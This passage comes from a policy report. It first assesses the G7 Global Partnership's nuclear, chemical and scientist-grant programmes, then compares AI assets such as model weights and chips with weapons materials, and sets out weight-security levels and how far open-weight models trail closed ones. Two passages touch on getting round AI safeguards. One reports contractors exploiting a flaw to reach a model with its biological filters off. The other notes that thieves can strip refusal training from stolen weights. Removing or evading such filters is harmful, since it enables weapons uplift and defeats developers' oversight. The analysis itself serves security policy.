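2. China carried out the conversion. The NNSA, the American agency responsible for nuclear security work abroad, dates its completion to October 2018, a month earlier than the Partnership's own report.
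3. Workers loaded the old fuel into a special transport cask. IAEA inspectors and experts from the United States, China, Russia and the Czech Republic monitored them.
4. A cargo plane flew the cask to China. It reached the China Institute of Atomic Energy on 6 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Nigeria becomes HEU free*.

The partners had already converted a reactor of the same type in Ghana in July 2017 and sent its fuel back to China. After the Nigerian shipment, the IAEA reported that all 11 research reactors operating in Africa ran on low-enriched uranium.

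China had several reasons to help. It knew the design, it had supplied the fuel, and a theft would have embarrassed it. The conversion also fulfilled a commitment made during the nuclear security summits, leaders' meetings held between 2010 and 2016. Everyone could cooperate through the IAEA without joining a G7 body.

The case is good evidence that rivals can work together on a narrow technical job when the host asks for it and the supplier wants its material back. It is much weaker evidence that China would accept foreign help at home. The uranium went to China, so no foreigner had to enter a secret Chinese site, and Beijing did not have to admit that any of its own stores needed better protection.

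### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered American departments to stop participating in and funding 66 international bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists 31 as United Nations bodies and 35 as non-UN bodies.

The order affected one institution that holds or spends threat reduction money, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine. The IAEA and the OPCW are not on the list, and the United States did not leave the Global Partnership. US representatives attended the working group's meeting in Paris five weeks later, according to the ISTC.

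But attendance is a poor guide to future funding. A country that leaves a treaty body has to announce it, and one that stops paying its dues builds up a visible debt. In the Partnership, the United States could keep its seat and attend every meeting while approving no new projects, and this would take time to appear in the annexes.

### The coordination unit and the next chair

The chair changes every January, so officials who have spent a year learning how the Partnership works hand over to others who have to start again. In February 2025 Termorshuizen told members that Canada would try to "formalize a small coordination unit" for the behind-the-scenes work, which suggests that some staff were already doing it informally. Canada had set up the unit by the end of the year. The unit is the nearest thing the Partnership has to a secretariat, and it can keep records and contacts from one year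 to the next. But it cannot make a member pay or report, and it may not last if Canada's government loses interest.

France took over in January 2026 and promised to approach countries and organisations firmly committed to threat reduction, to "potentially expand the GP membership" (Global Partnership, 2026). Davenport still counted 31 members in March, and no country appears to have joined since. Canada had made similar approaches in 2025, but membership did not grow. The ISTC expected the working group to meet again in November, which would give France one more chance to present a new member.

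The United States will take over the G7 presidency in 2027 (enikos.gr, *Σύνοδος της G7 στο Παρίσι*) and will therefore chair the Partnership. In 2012, the last time it held the chair before Russia's exclusion, it opened every meeting to all members, created the expert subgroups and recruited Mexico. The administration that will hold the chair in 2027 has just withdrawn from 66 international bodies. It could use the position to press other members to pay more, or it could do very little and leave the new coordination unit to keep the work going largely by itself.

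## Whether the money has reduced the danger

Donors have fairly good records of what their money bought, but they know much less about how much it lowered the chance that somebody would steal a weapon or the material for one. Dismantling a submarine or fencing a site reduces that risk only if thieves might have targeted it and would not steal from somewhere else instead.

### What donors can count

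When officials who worked on the Partnership list its achievements, they usually start with the destruction of Russia's chemical weapons and the dismantling of its retired nuclear submarines, as they did in interviews for the Arms Control Association. Heyes (2011), in *Evaluation of the Global Partnership Programme*, called the almost finished work on 190 submarines one of the most significant results of the first eight years.

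The Government of Canada's *Summative Evaluation of the Global Partnership Program* (2013) contains some of the most detailed published figures for a single donor. The table combines them with results from other donors.

| Work | Output | Who did what |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | About 190 dismantled | Canada paid for 16. The United States had already built a defuelling facility at one of the shipyards. Japan began with a pilot project on one boat. |
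| Submarine fuel | More than 8,000 fuel assemblies removed from 35 reactors | Canada |
| Chemical weapons | 64% of Russia's 40,000 tonnes destroyed by the time of the Canadian evaluation | Russia ran the programme. The United States paid for most of the main plant at Shchuch'ye, and Britain, Canada and others for equipment and infrastructure. |
| Warhead stores | Security upgraded at 24 sites by May 2012 | United States |
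| Stores of weapons-grade nuclear material | Security upgraded at six sites | Canada, with Russia's atomic energy agency |
| Weapons scientists | Nearly 4,000 given research money | Canada, mainly through the science centres in Moscow and Kyiv |

Some of these outputs reduce risk more directly than others. Canada chose to work at Shchuch'ye and at Kizner, another Russian depot, because their nerve agents were in munitions that a person could carry. Destroying one of these shells removes the risk that someone will steal it.

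It is harder to judge how much the work on the submarines reduced the danger. The Canadian evaluators wrote that the recovered fuel contained about 11 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and concluded that the work had curbed a serious proliferation threat. But used reactor fuel is at first so radioactive that it is dangerous to steal and difficult to process. That protection weakens as the fuel ages, so the boats could not safely be left forever, but for most of the period a thief would have found easier targets. Canada's other reason for the work, keeping radioactive waste out of the Arctic, is easier to defend.

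It is also hard to tell how much each country achieved. Several countries contributed to destroying the same chemical weapons, and each can truthfully report that it helped Russia destroy some 25,000 tonnes. The Canadian evaluators acknowledged that joint projects made it difficult to isolate Canada's part. They relied on partner governments' reports and on interviews with American and British officials, whose governments were claiming credit for the same work.

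Destroying a stockpile also doesn't reduce a government's ability to make more. Russia has since used toxic chemicals against Ukraine, as Davenport noted, but this doesn't mean the earlier programme failed, because its main purpose was to keep terrorists away from the old shells.

### Why a quiet record proves little

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb, but that is weak evidence that threat reduction has worked, because catastrophic thefts were probably unlikely in any given year even without it.

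Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic theft was 2% each year without the programme, and that the programme, if it works, halves this to 1%. The chance of going twenty years without such a theft is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%, if the programme does nothing, and 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, if it works. Twenty years without a catastrophic theft are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the programme works. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should then put the chance that it works at 55%. It would take about 227 years without such a theft for the ratio to reach ten to one.

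Yet the programme in this example lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe in twenty years from 33% to 18%. A reduction of that size can be worth billions of dollars and still be impossible to detect from the historical record.

Counting smaller and more frequent crimes would give evaluators more data, but the counts vary widely with what they include. According to the Canadian evaluation, Russia's interior ministry recorded 8,793 crimes in 1993 alone that involved the theft or sale of materials with some possible use in weapons. The IAEA's database had just over 500 confirmed cases of nuclear trafficking from 1993 to 2002. Bunn's list, which covers only bomb material, has 15 entries.

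These counts can also rise when security improves. If a donor pays for detectors at a border, customs officers will probably catch more smugglers, and recorded cases will rise. Better accounting at a plant can reveal thefts from years before. An evaluator who assumed that more recorded cases meant more smuggling or theft would conclude that the project had made things worse.

Testing security directly would be more useful. Testers could try to get past the guards, check whether the alarms work, or compare a store's records with what is on the shelves. Running the same tests before and after an upgrade, at sites that received help and at similar ones that did not, would show how much harder theft had become. But few governments would let foreigners run such tests at a weapons site, and none would want to publish the results, because thieves could exploit the weaknesses they revealed.

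### How Canada has judged its own programme

Canada has evaluated its part of the Partnership several times. In 2006 the consulting firm Goss Gilroy reviewed documents, interviewed people in Canada and abroad, and studied large projects in four areas of work. It found that the programme was still highly relevant to Canadian policy. But a programme can be relevant because it addresses a real danger and still not reduce that danger much.

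The 2013 evaluation examined results more closely. The foreign ministry's own evaluation division conducted it, interviewing 94 people and travelling to Moscow, London and Washington. The findings were very favourable: the programme had achieved its aims in the former Soviet Union on time and about 15% under budget, with administrative costs of around 10%. The evaluators judged the programme good value, though they admitted that they could not easily put a monetary figure on avoiding a catastrophe.

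They had not seen the sites, because getting permission to enter secure Russian facilities would have taken too long. Instead, they met Russian officials elsewhere or telephoned them. The recipients had an interest in describing the work favourably, as did the Canadian managers whose future budgets depended on it. The finding that an upgrade had taken place is probably reliable, because contracts and payments leave records. Any finding about how well guards were using the new equipment had less evidence behind it.

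The evaluators also concluded that the programme had delivered on all its commitments in the former Soviet Union, although one of its main biological projects had failed. Canada had planned to build a high-containment laboratory in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, but the project collapsed just before construction was due to start. The evaluation discusses this failure, but its overall verdict does not reflect it.

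Goss Gilroy returned for the most recent evaluation, Global Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of the Weapons Threat Reduction Program (WTRP), 2018-19 to 2023-24* (2025). Canada had spent more than C$528 million over those six years. The evaluators divided the expected results into three stages:

1. People and organisations gain knowledge, skills or equipment.
2. They use these to prevent, detect or respond to threats.
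3. The threats themselves become smaller.

The evaluators found strong evidence for the first stage and some for the second. For example, Canadian money helped restore the radiation detectors at the Port of Beirut, so customs officers could again check cargo for nuclear material. For the third stage, the evaluators found progress "difficult to assess and attribute" to the programme.

They tried to bridge this gap with contribution analysis, which involves listing the steps that should lead from a project to its goal and checking for evidence that each one happened. If customs officers have detectors, know how to use them and have their superiors' support, it is reasonable to expect fewer smugglers to succeed. This is better than counting detectors, but it cannot show how much difference the project made, because every step could go as planned at the port of Beirut while smugglers used a different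 one.

Poor records made Canada's projects harder to evaluate. Canada introduced a formal system for tracking results only after an evaluation in 2016, and older projects had never had to report whether they achieved their goals. Most of the newer projects had not run long enough to show results. More than half of the projects were also recorded by region rather than by country, so the evaluators could not work out what the money had done in each country.

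The COVID-19 pandemic was an unplanned test of the biological work. Canada had equipped three laboratories in Ghana to look for infectious diseases in animals. When the only laboratory in the country that tested for COVID-19 was overwhelmed, these three were able to help. In South-East Asia, officials from ten countries shared information about the pandemic through a network of emergency centres that the programme had supported. Both cases are good evidence that the equipment and contacts were usable, but weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, where concealment and criminal investigation also matter.

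The pandemic also shows that spending recorded as threat reduction can have a broader purpose. One COVID-19 project accounted for C$90 million of the C$237 million that Canada spent on biological security in those six years. The project may have saved many lives, but because the total includes it, Canada's spending per laboratory secured would be a misleading measure of the cost of preventing bioterrorism.

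### The evaluations of the whole Partnership

The members first reviewed the Partnership together in 2007, halfway through its original ten years. The leaders had called for an "impartial assessment" at their summit in St Petersburg, but the members wrote the conclusions themselves, after discussing the work with scientists and non-governmental organisations at a two-day meeting in February. The Global Partnership Working Group declared that its work had made the world safer, but gave no figures for submarines, shells or anything else. Both the donors and Russia, the main recipient, had reason to want the programme to continue.

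The review is more useful on practical problems, because members had direct experience of these and were less able to judge how much safer the world was. They had learned to settle access, tax and legal terms before starting work, and had found several ways for small donors to take part.

Nearly twenty years later, the members hired Chatham House, a research institute in London, to carry out the first independent evaluation of the Partnership as a whole. Canada's Weapons Threat Reduction Program and Britain's International Biological Security Programme paid for it, and Chatham House completed its report in February 2026.

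Chatham House concentrated on how the Global Partnership works, including how members share information, choose priorities, start projects and report on them. Members have carried out thousands of projects since 2002, and examining the results of each would have been a far larger job, so Chatham House made what the Partnership calls a "high-level review" of 13 projects or groups of projects, chosen to represent the rest.

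According to the Partnership's summary, the evaluation concluded that the Partnership had played a decisive role in reducing the risks it was set up to address. The evaluation also found that it was still the international body best placed to coordinate such work, and that its disappearance would leave a dangerous gap. The evaluators valued its link to the G7, its informality and its commitment to projects lasting several years.

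The method supports this verdict better on coordination than on risk reduction. Researchers can tell whether the Partnership helps members coordinate by studying how they share plans. But a quick look at 13 cases is weak evidence that the Partnership played a decisive role in reducing risk. Members reported 344 projects for 2025 alone, and large projects such as the chemical weapons plants differ so much from training courses that any sample of 13 probably could not represent them all.

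The criticisms are more specific. The evaluators pointed to the Partnership's Western image, poor continuity from one presidency to the next, and passive members, some of whom do not always come to meetings. Money and leadership come from a few countries, and much depends on individual officials who care about the work. The evaluators concluded that the Partnership was achieving its aims but could achieve more.

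Canada's 2025 evaluation also suggests that funding was concentrated among a few donors. Canadian officials had been running the matchmaking process and the website as an informal secretariat. Organisations told the evaluators that matchmaking was a good idea in theory, but that most of the money came from Canada, the United States and Britain. Some had stopped sending in proposals because they did not expect to reach new donors.

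Two of those three countries paid for the Chatham House study, and its complaints about passive members are mainly about other countries. The complaints may still be right, since Global Affairs Canada heard much the same from people who had tried to use the system. But a donor that wants others to pay more benefits from findings that the Partnership is indispensable and that some members neglect it. An evaluation paid for by all the members, or by a body outside the Partnership, would be easier to trust on this point.

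Chatham House made 17 recommendations under four headings: policy, membership and participation, raising the Partnership's profile, and operations. The members promised to respond to each one and to prepare a collective reply. France said at the start of its presidency that it would incorporate the findings into the Partnership's work. Its three aims for 2026 (governance, new members and publicity) closely match the headings. The Global Partnership's news page has documents from as late as June 2026 but no collective reply. The members may have agreed on one privately or may still be writing it.

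### Whether grants kept scientists from selling their knowledge

Research on scientists comes closer than these evaluations to comparing people who received help with people who did not. Researchers can ask scientists about selling their knowledge, which they cannot do with potential thieves.

For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber asked 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists whether they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. About a fifth said they would. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, and Ball and Gerber concluded that the assistance programmes worked.

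The survey is valuable because it measured an effect on scientists' intentions rather than counting grants. Still, there are three reasons to be careful with the result. First, most people who say they would consider a job abroad never take one, and someone seriously planning to work for Iran might not admit it to an interviewer. Second, grants usually went to scientists with a good research record and some contact with foreign colleagues, who had better prospects in Europe or America whether or not they got the grant. Part of the difference between the two groups may therefore have existed before anyone was paid. Third, a physicist's willingness to move to North Korea is dangerous only if he knows something that would help it build weapons.

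The GAO found a serious weakness in 2007 when it audited an Energy Department programme that paid scientists in Russia and other countries to work on commercial projects with American companies. The department said it had supported more than 16,770 people. The auditors reviewed 97 projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 people involved had not claimed any experience with weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes they interviewed did not consider their own scientists a proliferation risk.

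The department also credited the programme with creating 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs, but it had relied on companies and institutes to report these honestly and had not checked the figures independently. The number of long-term jobs matters because grants lasted only a few years. The programme could have a lasting effect only if scientists had another source of income when the money ran out.

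People without weapons experience may still be relevant, because weapons programmes need engineers and technicians, and a project that employs a former weapons designer may need colleagues from other fields. But the total number of people paid is a poor measure of how many dangerous experts stayed in peaceful work. Together, the survey and the audit suggest that grants probably made some scientists less willing to leave, and that much of the money went to people whose departure would have done little harm.

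The case for paying scientists was strongest in the early 1990s, when the weapons laboratories could not pay salaries. Canada's programme began in 2003, after the Russian economy had started to recover. The Canadian evaluators counted about 450 research and training projects worth nearly C$100 million, and judged that these had achieved their aims. But rising Russian incomes would also have reduced the temptation to leave during those years, and we cannot tell from the number of grants how much of the effect was due to the programme.

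By 2013 Canada had decided to stop supporting both science centres, partly because they had been slow to restructure and partly because it wanted to engage scientists outside the former Soviet Union. The centres continued with other donors. They may still be useful for contacts with scientists, but a donor cannot tell from a list of thousands of completed projects whether the people who worked on them would otherwise have worked on weapons.

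### What remains after the donors leave

Destroying or removing material leaves nothing for donors to maintain, but the fences, cameras and inventory systems at Russian sites depend on people who repair them, train new guards and respond to alarms.

It is unclear how well Russia has maintained those systems since it ended most of the cooperation in 2014. It can afford to maintain them, since the 2007 review noted that Russia had considerably increased its own spending on the Partnership's work, and no government wants to lose nuclear material. But the United States had been paying for some measures that Russia would not have bought for itself, and those are the most likely to have lapsed. An expensive inventory check that might reveal a dishonest employee is easier for a site's director to postpone than a fence, whose value is obvious, even though insiders are among the hardest thieves to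 stop.

No major theft has come to light since 2014, but such thefts are so rare that a dozen years without a known case would be likely even if security had become noticeably worse. Outsiders had little direct evidence even before the cooperation ended. The Canadian evaluators, for example, could not get into the sites in time.

Donors have tried to make newer projects last longer. In Thailand, Canada helped set up a national training centre for nuclear security and then paid to train instructors across the region, with Thai officials sharing in the decisions. A country with its own instructors can train new guards without bringing in foreigners. Global Affairs Canada found that short, isolated courses did worse, especially when organisers invited people who were too senior to use the training or were about to change jobs. Its evaluators also recommended planning for equipment maintenance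 from the start. Maintenance is less attractive to donors than opening a new building, but it often determines whether the building is still useful ten years later.

Political changes can undo even a well-designed project. Canada funded a plan to move uranium from Kazakhstan to Russia for disposal, but after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the partners secured the uranium in place instead. That was probably the best choice available, but it requires continued funding, whereas disposal would have been a permanent solution.

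### What would have happened without the money

Some of these results would have happened anyway, though perhaps years later. The evidence is too limited to give percentages, but it is enough for a rough judgment about each kind of work.

| Result | Was it additional? | Does it last without donors? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing bomb-grade uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994 and Nigeria in 2018 | Very probably | Yes |
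| Guarding Russian warheads and bomb material in the 1990s and early 2000s | Probably, for most of it | Only if Russia maintains the systems |
| Destroying Russia's chemical weapons | Partly, mainly by making it happen sooner | Yes, though Russia can make more |
| Dismantling submarines | Partly, again mainly in timing | Yes |
| Paying weapons scientists | For some of them, mostly in the early years | Only if they found other work |
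| Later security upgrades that Russia could afford | Uncertain, and least likely for measures it wanted anyway | Only if Russia maintains them |

The main benefit of foreign help in destroying Russia's chemical weapons was probably that it shortened the period in which a thief could have taken a shell. Russia had ratified the treaty banning the weapons in 1997, but by 2002 it clearly could not meet the treaty's deadline without help. It later got an extension to April 2012 and missed that too. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed the last of its declared stock, after most foreign assistance had ended. So Russia was willing to finish the work with its own money once it had the plants and could pay to run them.

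The benefit was larger for bomb material in the 1990s, because the danger was greatest when Russia was least able to pay for security. According to the Canadian evaluators, only about a quarter of the nuclear material that Russia inherited was properly secured against theft or sabotage. A site that could not pay its staff was unlikely to buy new alarms. But an upgrade in 1995 did more good than the same upgrade in 2010, when Russia could have paid for it and fewer desperate employees were looking for material to sell.

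The effect of the Partnership itself is separate from the effect of the money. Most American results would probably have happened without the Partnership, since the United States could count spending it had already planned towards its pledge. The Partnership's contribution is easier to see among the other donors. Canada had no programme of comparable size before 2002, then made its pledge at a summit it was hosting and kept spending after the first ten years. The submarines Canada paid to dismantle and the railway at Shchuch'ye are better evidence for the value of acting together than the much larger American total.

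## What the dangerous assets are in AI, and who holds them

Threat reduction had its most lasting results with objects that technicians could count, move and destroy, such as drums of uranium and artillery shells. In AI, only the chips are such objects. The other assets that could let their holders cause mass harm are computer files and people's knowledge.

### The assets and their holders

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up an AI model. Someone who copies them can run the model on other machines, where its developer cannot monitor it. They can often easily reverse the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute.

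The harm from stolen weights depends on what the model can do. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* from Anthropic, an American developer, describes the company's most powerful models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's own services block such requests with filters, but a thief would run the weights without those filters.

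Few companies hold the weights of the most capable models. A table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows that in spring 2026 the highest-scoring models all came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, which kept those weights private. In China, Alibaba also keeps some weights private, but Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish theirs for anyone to download. Some holders are outside the United States and China. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including Naver in South Korea, Cohere in Canada and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Not all the models are public. Anthropic told reporters that it regularly trains experimental models it does not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

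Advanced chips are the processors that train and run these models. A group with enough of them could run thousands of copies of a stolen model, or train one of its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that few companies can make such chips, that Taiwan is central to their production, and that most of the chips sit in large data centres. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of these centres and rent out the chips. Some developers, including Anthropic, are building their own data centres. The state where a data centre stands also matters, because its police and courts decide what happens after a theft.

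Training methods are the techniques and experimental results that a developer keeps to itself, such as how it prepares data or keeps a long training run stable. They harm nobody directly, but they could save a competitor with enough chips years of work. The developers hold them, mostly in internal documents and in what their staff know.

Hazardous biological data includes measurements of which genetic changes make a virus spread more easily or escape immunity. Biological design tools are AI models that learn from such data and propose new proteins or genes. Universities, companies and public databases hold much of this material. No one needs to steal data that researchers have already published. Anyone misusing the data or tools would still need a laboratory and physical DNA, and companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for known pathogens.

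Expert staff could rebuild some of these assets for another employer. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They also write that officials in an adversarial country might pressure a visiting researcher to reveal secrets before letting the researcher leave. Unlike the unpaid weapons scientists of the 1990s, AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world.

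### How they compare with weapons materials

The table sets these assets beside four that donors already know how to deal with, or have at least tried to.

| Asset | Can inspectors count it? | Can a thief copy it? | Can border checks find it? | Can the owner recover it? | How long is it dangerous? | Can the holder afford to protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Yes, by weight | No | Sometimes | Yes, if police find it | Millions of years | Usually, but not in Russia in the 1990s |
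| Nerve agent | Yes, by weight | No | Rarely | Yes, if police find it | Weeks to decades | Usually |
| Pathogen | Poorly | Yes, by growing it | Hardly ever | Not reliably | Decades if frozen | Often not |
| Weapons know-how | No | Yes, by teaching it | No | No | Decades | Usually, but not in Russia in the 1990s |
| Advanced chips | Yes, one by one | No | Yes, in a search | Yes, if police find them | A few years at full value | Yes |
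| Model weights | Only known copies | Yes, exactly | No | No | Months to years, perhaps longer for biology | Yes against criminals, doubtful against a major state |
| Training methods | No | Yes | No | No | Months to years | Mostly |
| Biological data and design tools | Only known copies | Yes | No | No | Possibly decades | Companies can, some universities cannot |
| Expert staff | Yes | No, but they can teach others | Only by controlling travel | The person may return, but not the secrets | While their knowledge is current | Yes |

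Border detectors can miss enriched uranium because it gives off little radiation, which lead can block. Badly made sarin can break down within weeks, while purer nerve agent in a sealed shell can stay lethal for decades. Pathogens are hard to keep track of because a laboratory worker could take a trace from a vial without changing the number of vials.

A developer can list every copy of the weights it has made, but not the copies a thief has made. If police seized a stolen hard drive, they could not be sure that nobody had copied it first. The developer might not even notice the theft, because its own file would still be in place.

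Losing control of who uses a model is less serious than losing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside companies had exploited a flaw to get a digital key to its models. For about two weeks the key had given access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The weights were still on machines the company controlled, and nobody had taken them. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model.

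Model weights don't decay, so how long they stay dangerous depends on how quickly other people build defenses. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to an attacker as companies fix those flaws and users install the fixes. The human immune system can't be updated in the same way, and developing a vaccine usually takes much longer than fixing a program. A model that helps someone make a pathogen could therefore stay dangerous long after it is outdated. Old chips also keep working, but newer ones do the same job for less money, so a stolen batch gives its holder less of an advantage over time.

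Chips are closest to enriched uranium on most of these properties. Both are physical and hard to make, inspectors can count them, and thieves cannot copy them. Weights are closer to weapons know-how, which a thief can also copy without removing anything. But weights are easier to use, because a thief needs only suitable chips and the skill to run the model, while a stolen bomb design is of no use without engineers who understand it.

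### The comparison with fissile material

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the best-known case for treating AI assets like weapons materials. They argue that states should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". At the time, Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI.

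Their argument starts from the fact that governments have kept terrorists from getting nuclear weapons mainly by controlling the ingredient that is hardest to make. They think chips are the equivalent in AI, because making them, like enriching uranium, takes a complex and concentrated industry. As evidence that the quantity of chips also matters, they cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. Inspectors can also find chips because they are physical objects, unlike ideas and data.

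The proposed controls follow from this. Sellers would need a licence naming each chip and its buyer. Inspectors would compare the declared stock with the chips in the data centre, helped by cameras that reveal tampering. Owners would have to prove that they had scrapped obsolete chips.

Some of this could be easier with chips than with uranium, because a chip could work out its own location. It could do this to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places, then shut down if it was in the wrong country. It could also require a regularly renewed digital permit to keep running. Proponents accept that these features would be imperfect and would only supplement export controls.

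Nunn-Lugar has been cited as a precedent for cooperation between rivals. The United States wanted Russia to keep track of its uranium because neither country would gain if terrorists got it, and the same reasoning could arguably persuade China to safeguard its chips.

One reason to doubt how far the comparison between chips and uranium goes is that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls each year, while the uranium needed for a given bomb design does not. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scores about 148 on an index of general ability, against 126 for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi took just over a quarter as much computing. The correlation between computing and ability that Hendrycks and colleagues cite can still hold among models of the same age, but a limit on chips that kept a dangerous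 ability out of reach in 2023 might not do so three years later. The computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best earlier models within a year.

People can also use chips without possessing them, by renting them. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack with DeepSeek's V4-Pro model, using 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), would cost $1.19 at the developer's advertised price. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and confirm that none was missing, but the count would not identify which customer had rented them for an attack. Inspectors of a uranium store do not have this problem, because stored uranium is not rented to remote users.

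The third difficulty is that the United States has been trying to stop China from getting the best chips, whereas under Nunn-Lugar it did not object to Russia keeping the uranium it helped secure. Russia's government wanted to keep that uranium and could not pay to guard it. The smuggling example in *Superintelligence Strategy* is a shipment that a buyer in Singapore diverts to China. China's government could share the aim of keeping chips from terrorists and still refuse to declare its stock, since a complete list would also show the United States where its export controls had failed.

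The comparison with dangerous materials works best for training the newest models, which takes tens of thousands of chips in places that are hard to hide. It works much less well for running an existing model.

### Security levels for weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scheme for protecting weights, which it called the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains that RAND's researchers identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could manage each one. They then defined five security levels (SL), each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker:

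- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professional hackers who look for easy targets.
- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and most dishonest insiders.
- SL4 stops the ordinary operations of leading state intelligence services.
- SL5 stops those services even when the theft is one of their top priorities.

The level depends on the weakest of the 38 routes, since a thief needs only one. Strong encryption is little help if an employee can copy the weights onto a personal laptop.

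Developers do not publish their security level, so the available estimates come from outsiders. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk for the AI safety group FAR.AI, thought most leading developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with some perhaps starting on parts of SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article written after April 2026, puts them at roughly SL3. The difference could reflect slow progress or different guesses about the same defences.

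If they are about right, most criminals would fail to steal the weights, but a major state might well succeed. Anthropic's published goal is in line with this. The company hopes and expects its measures will keep its models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but says it cannot assure any specific level of protection against future attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing serious risks, includes recommendations for the whole industry. These mention SL4, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and would protect weights from insiders up to and including the chief executive. The recommendations do not show that any company, including Anthropic, has reached that level.

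The higher security levels are hard to reach because they conflict with how developers work. Researchers use the weights every day, and customers need quick answers from models running in many data centres. The surest protection is to cut the machines holding the weights off from outside networks. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible in the next one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its staff, though it had put less effort into the matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn RAND's top level into a standard that companies could adopt, as *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes.

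Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to protect model weights against the strongest states. They argue that it could take years of intense effort and would drive out foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They would aim to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, which is roughly SL3. This is a reasonable target if the main danger is a terrorist attack, but it overlooks the risk that a state steals the weights and guards them so badly that terrorists can steal them in turn.

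### How far open-weight models trail

Securing a closed model's weights matters less if someone else soon publishes a model that is just as capable. Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open-weight model and finding when a closed model first did about as well.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. For example, Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6, and three days later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, so Kimi lagged by about five months. Single comparisons like this are rough, because Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159.

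AISI tested only hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February 2026, but in the longest attack it got only as far as a model from November 2025.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
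| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, for models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI concluded that the gap in hacking had narrowed, but it is hard to tell from Epoch AI's later figure whether that continued, because the two organisations use different tests. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April 2026. Its simulated networks had no human defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models rank than of how likely they are to succeed against a real company. None of these estimates can include models that developers never release.

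The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was less impressed by the open models, judging GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in joint testing by CAISI and AISI but was still far behind the American leaders. Both findings are consistent with a lag of several months, because closed models have been improving so quickly that a few months can make a large difference.

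A model that is behind the leading ones can also do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Because open models catch up with closed ones within months, guarding a closed model's weights keeps its capabilities out of other hands for months rather than decades. It also means that few models need guarding at any one time. Uranium that a thief could have used in 1990 is just as usable today, but few people would bother to steal a language model from 2024 when they can download a better one. The delay is still useful if software companies use it to find and repair flaws with the help of the newest closed models.

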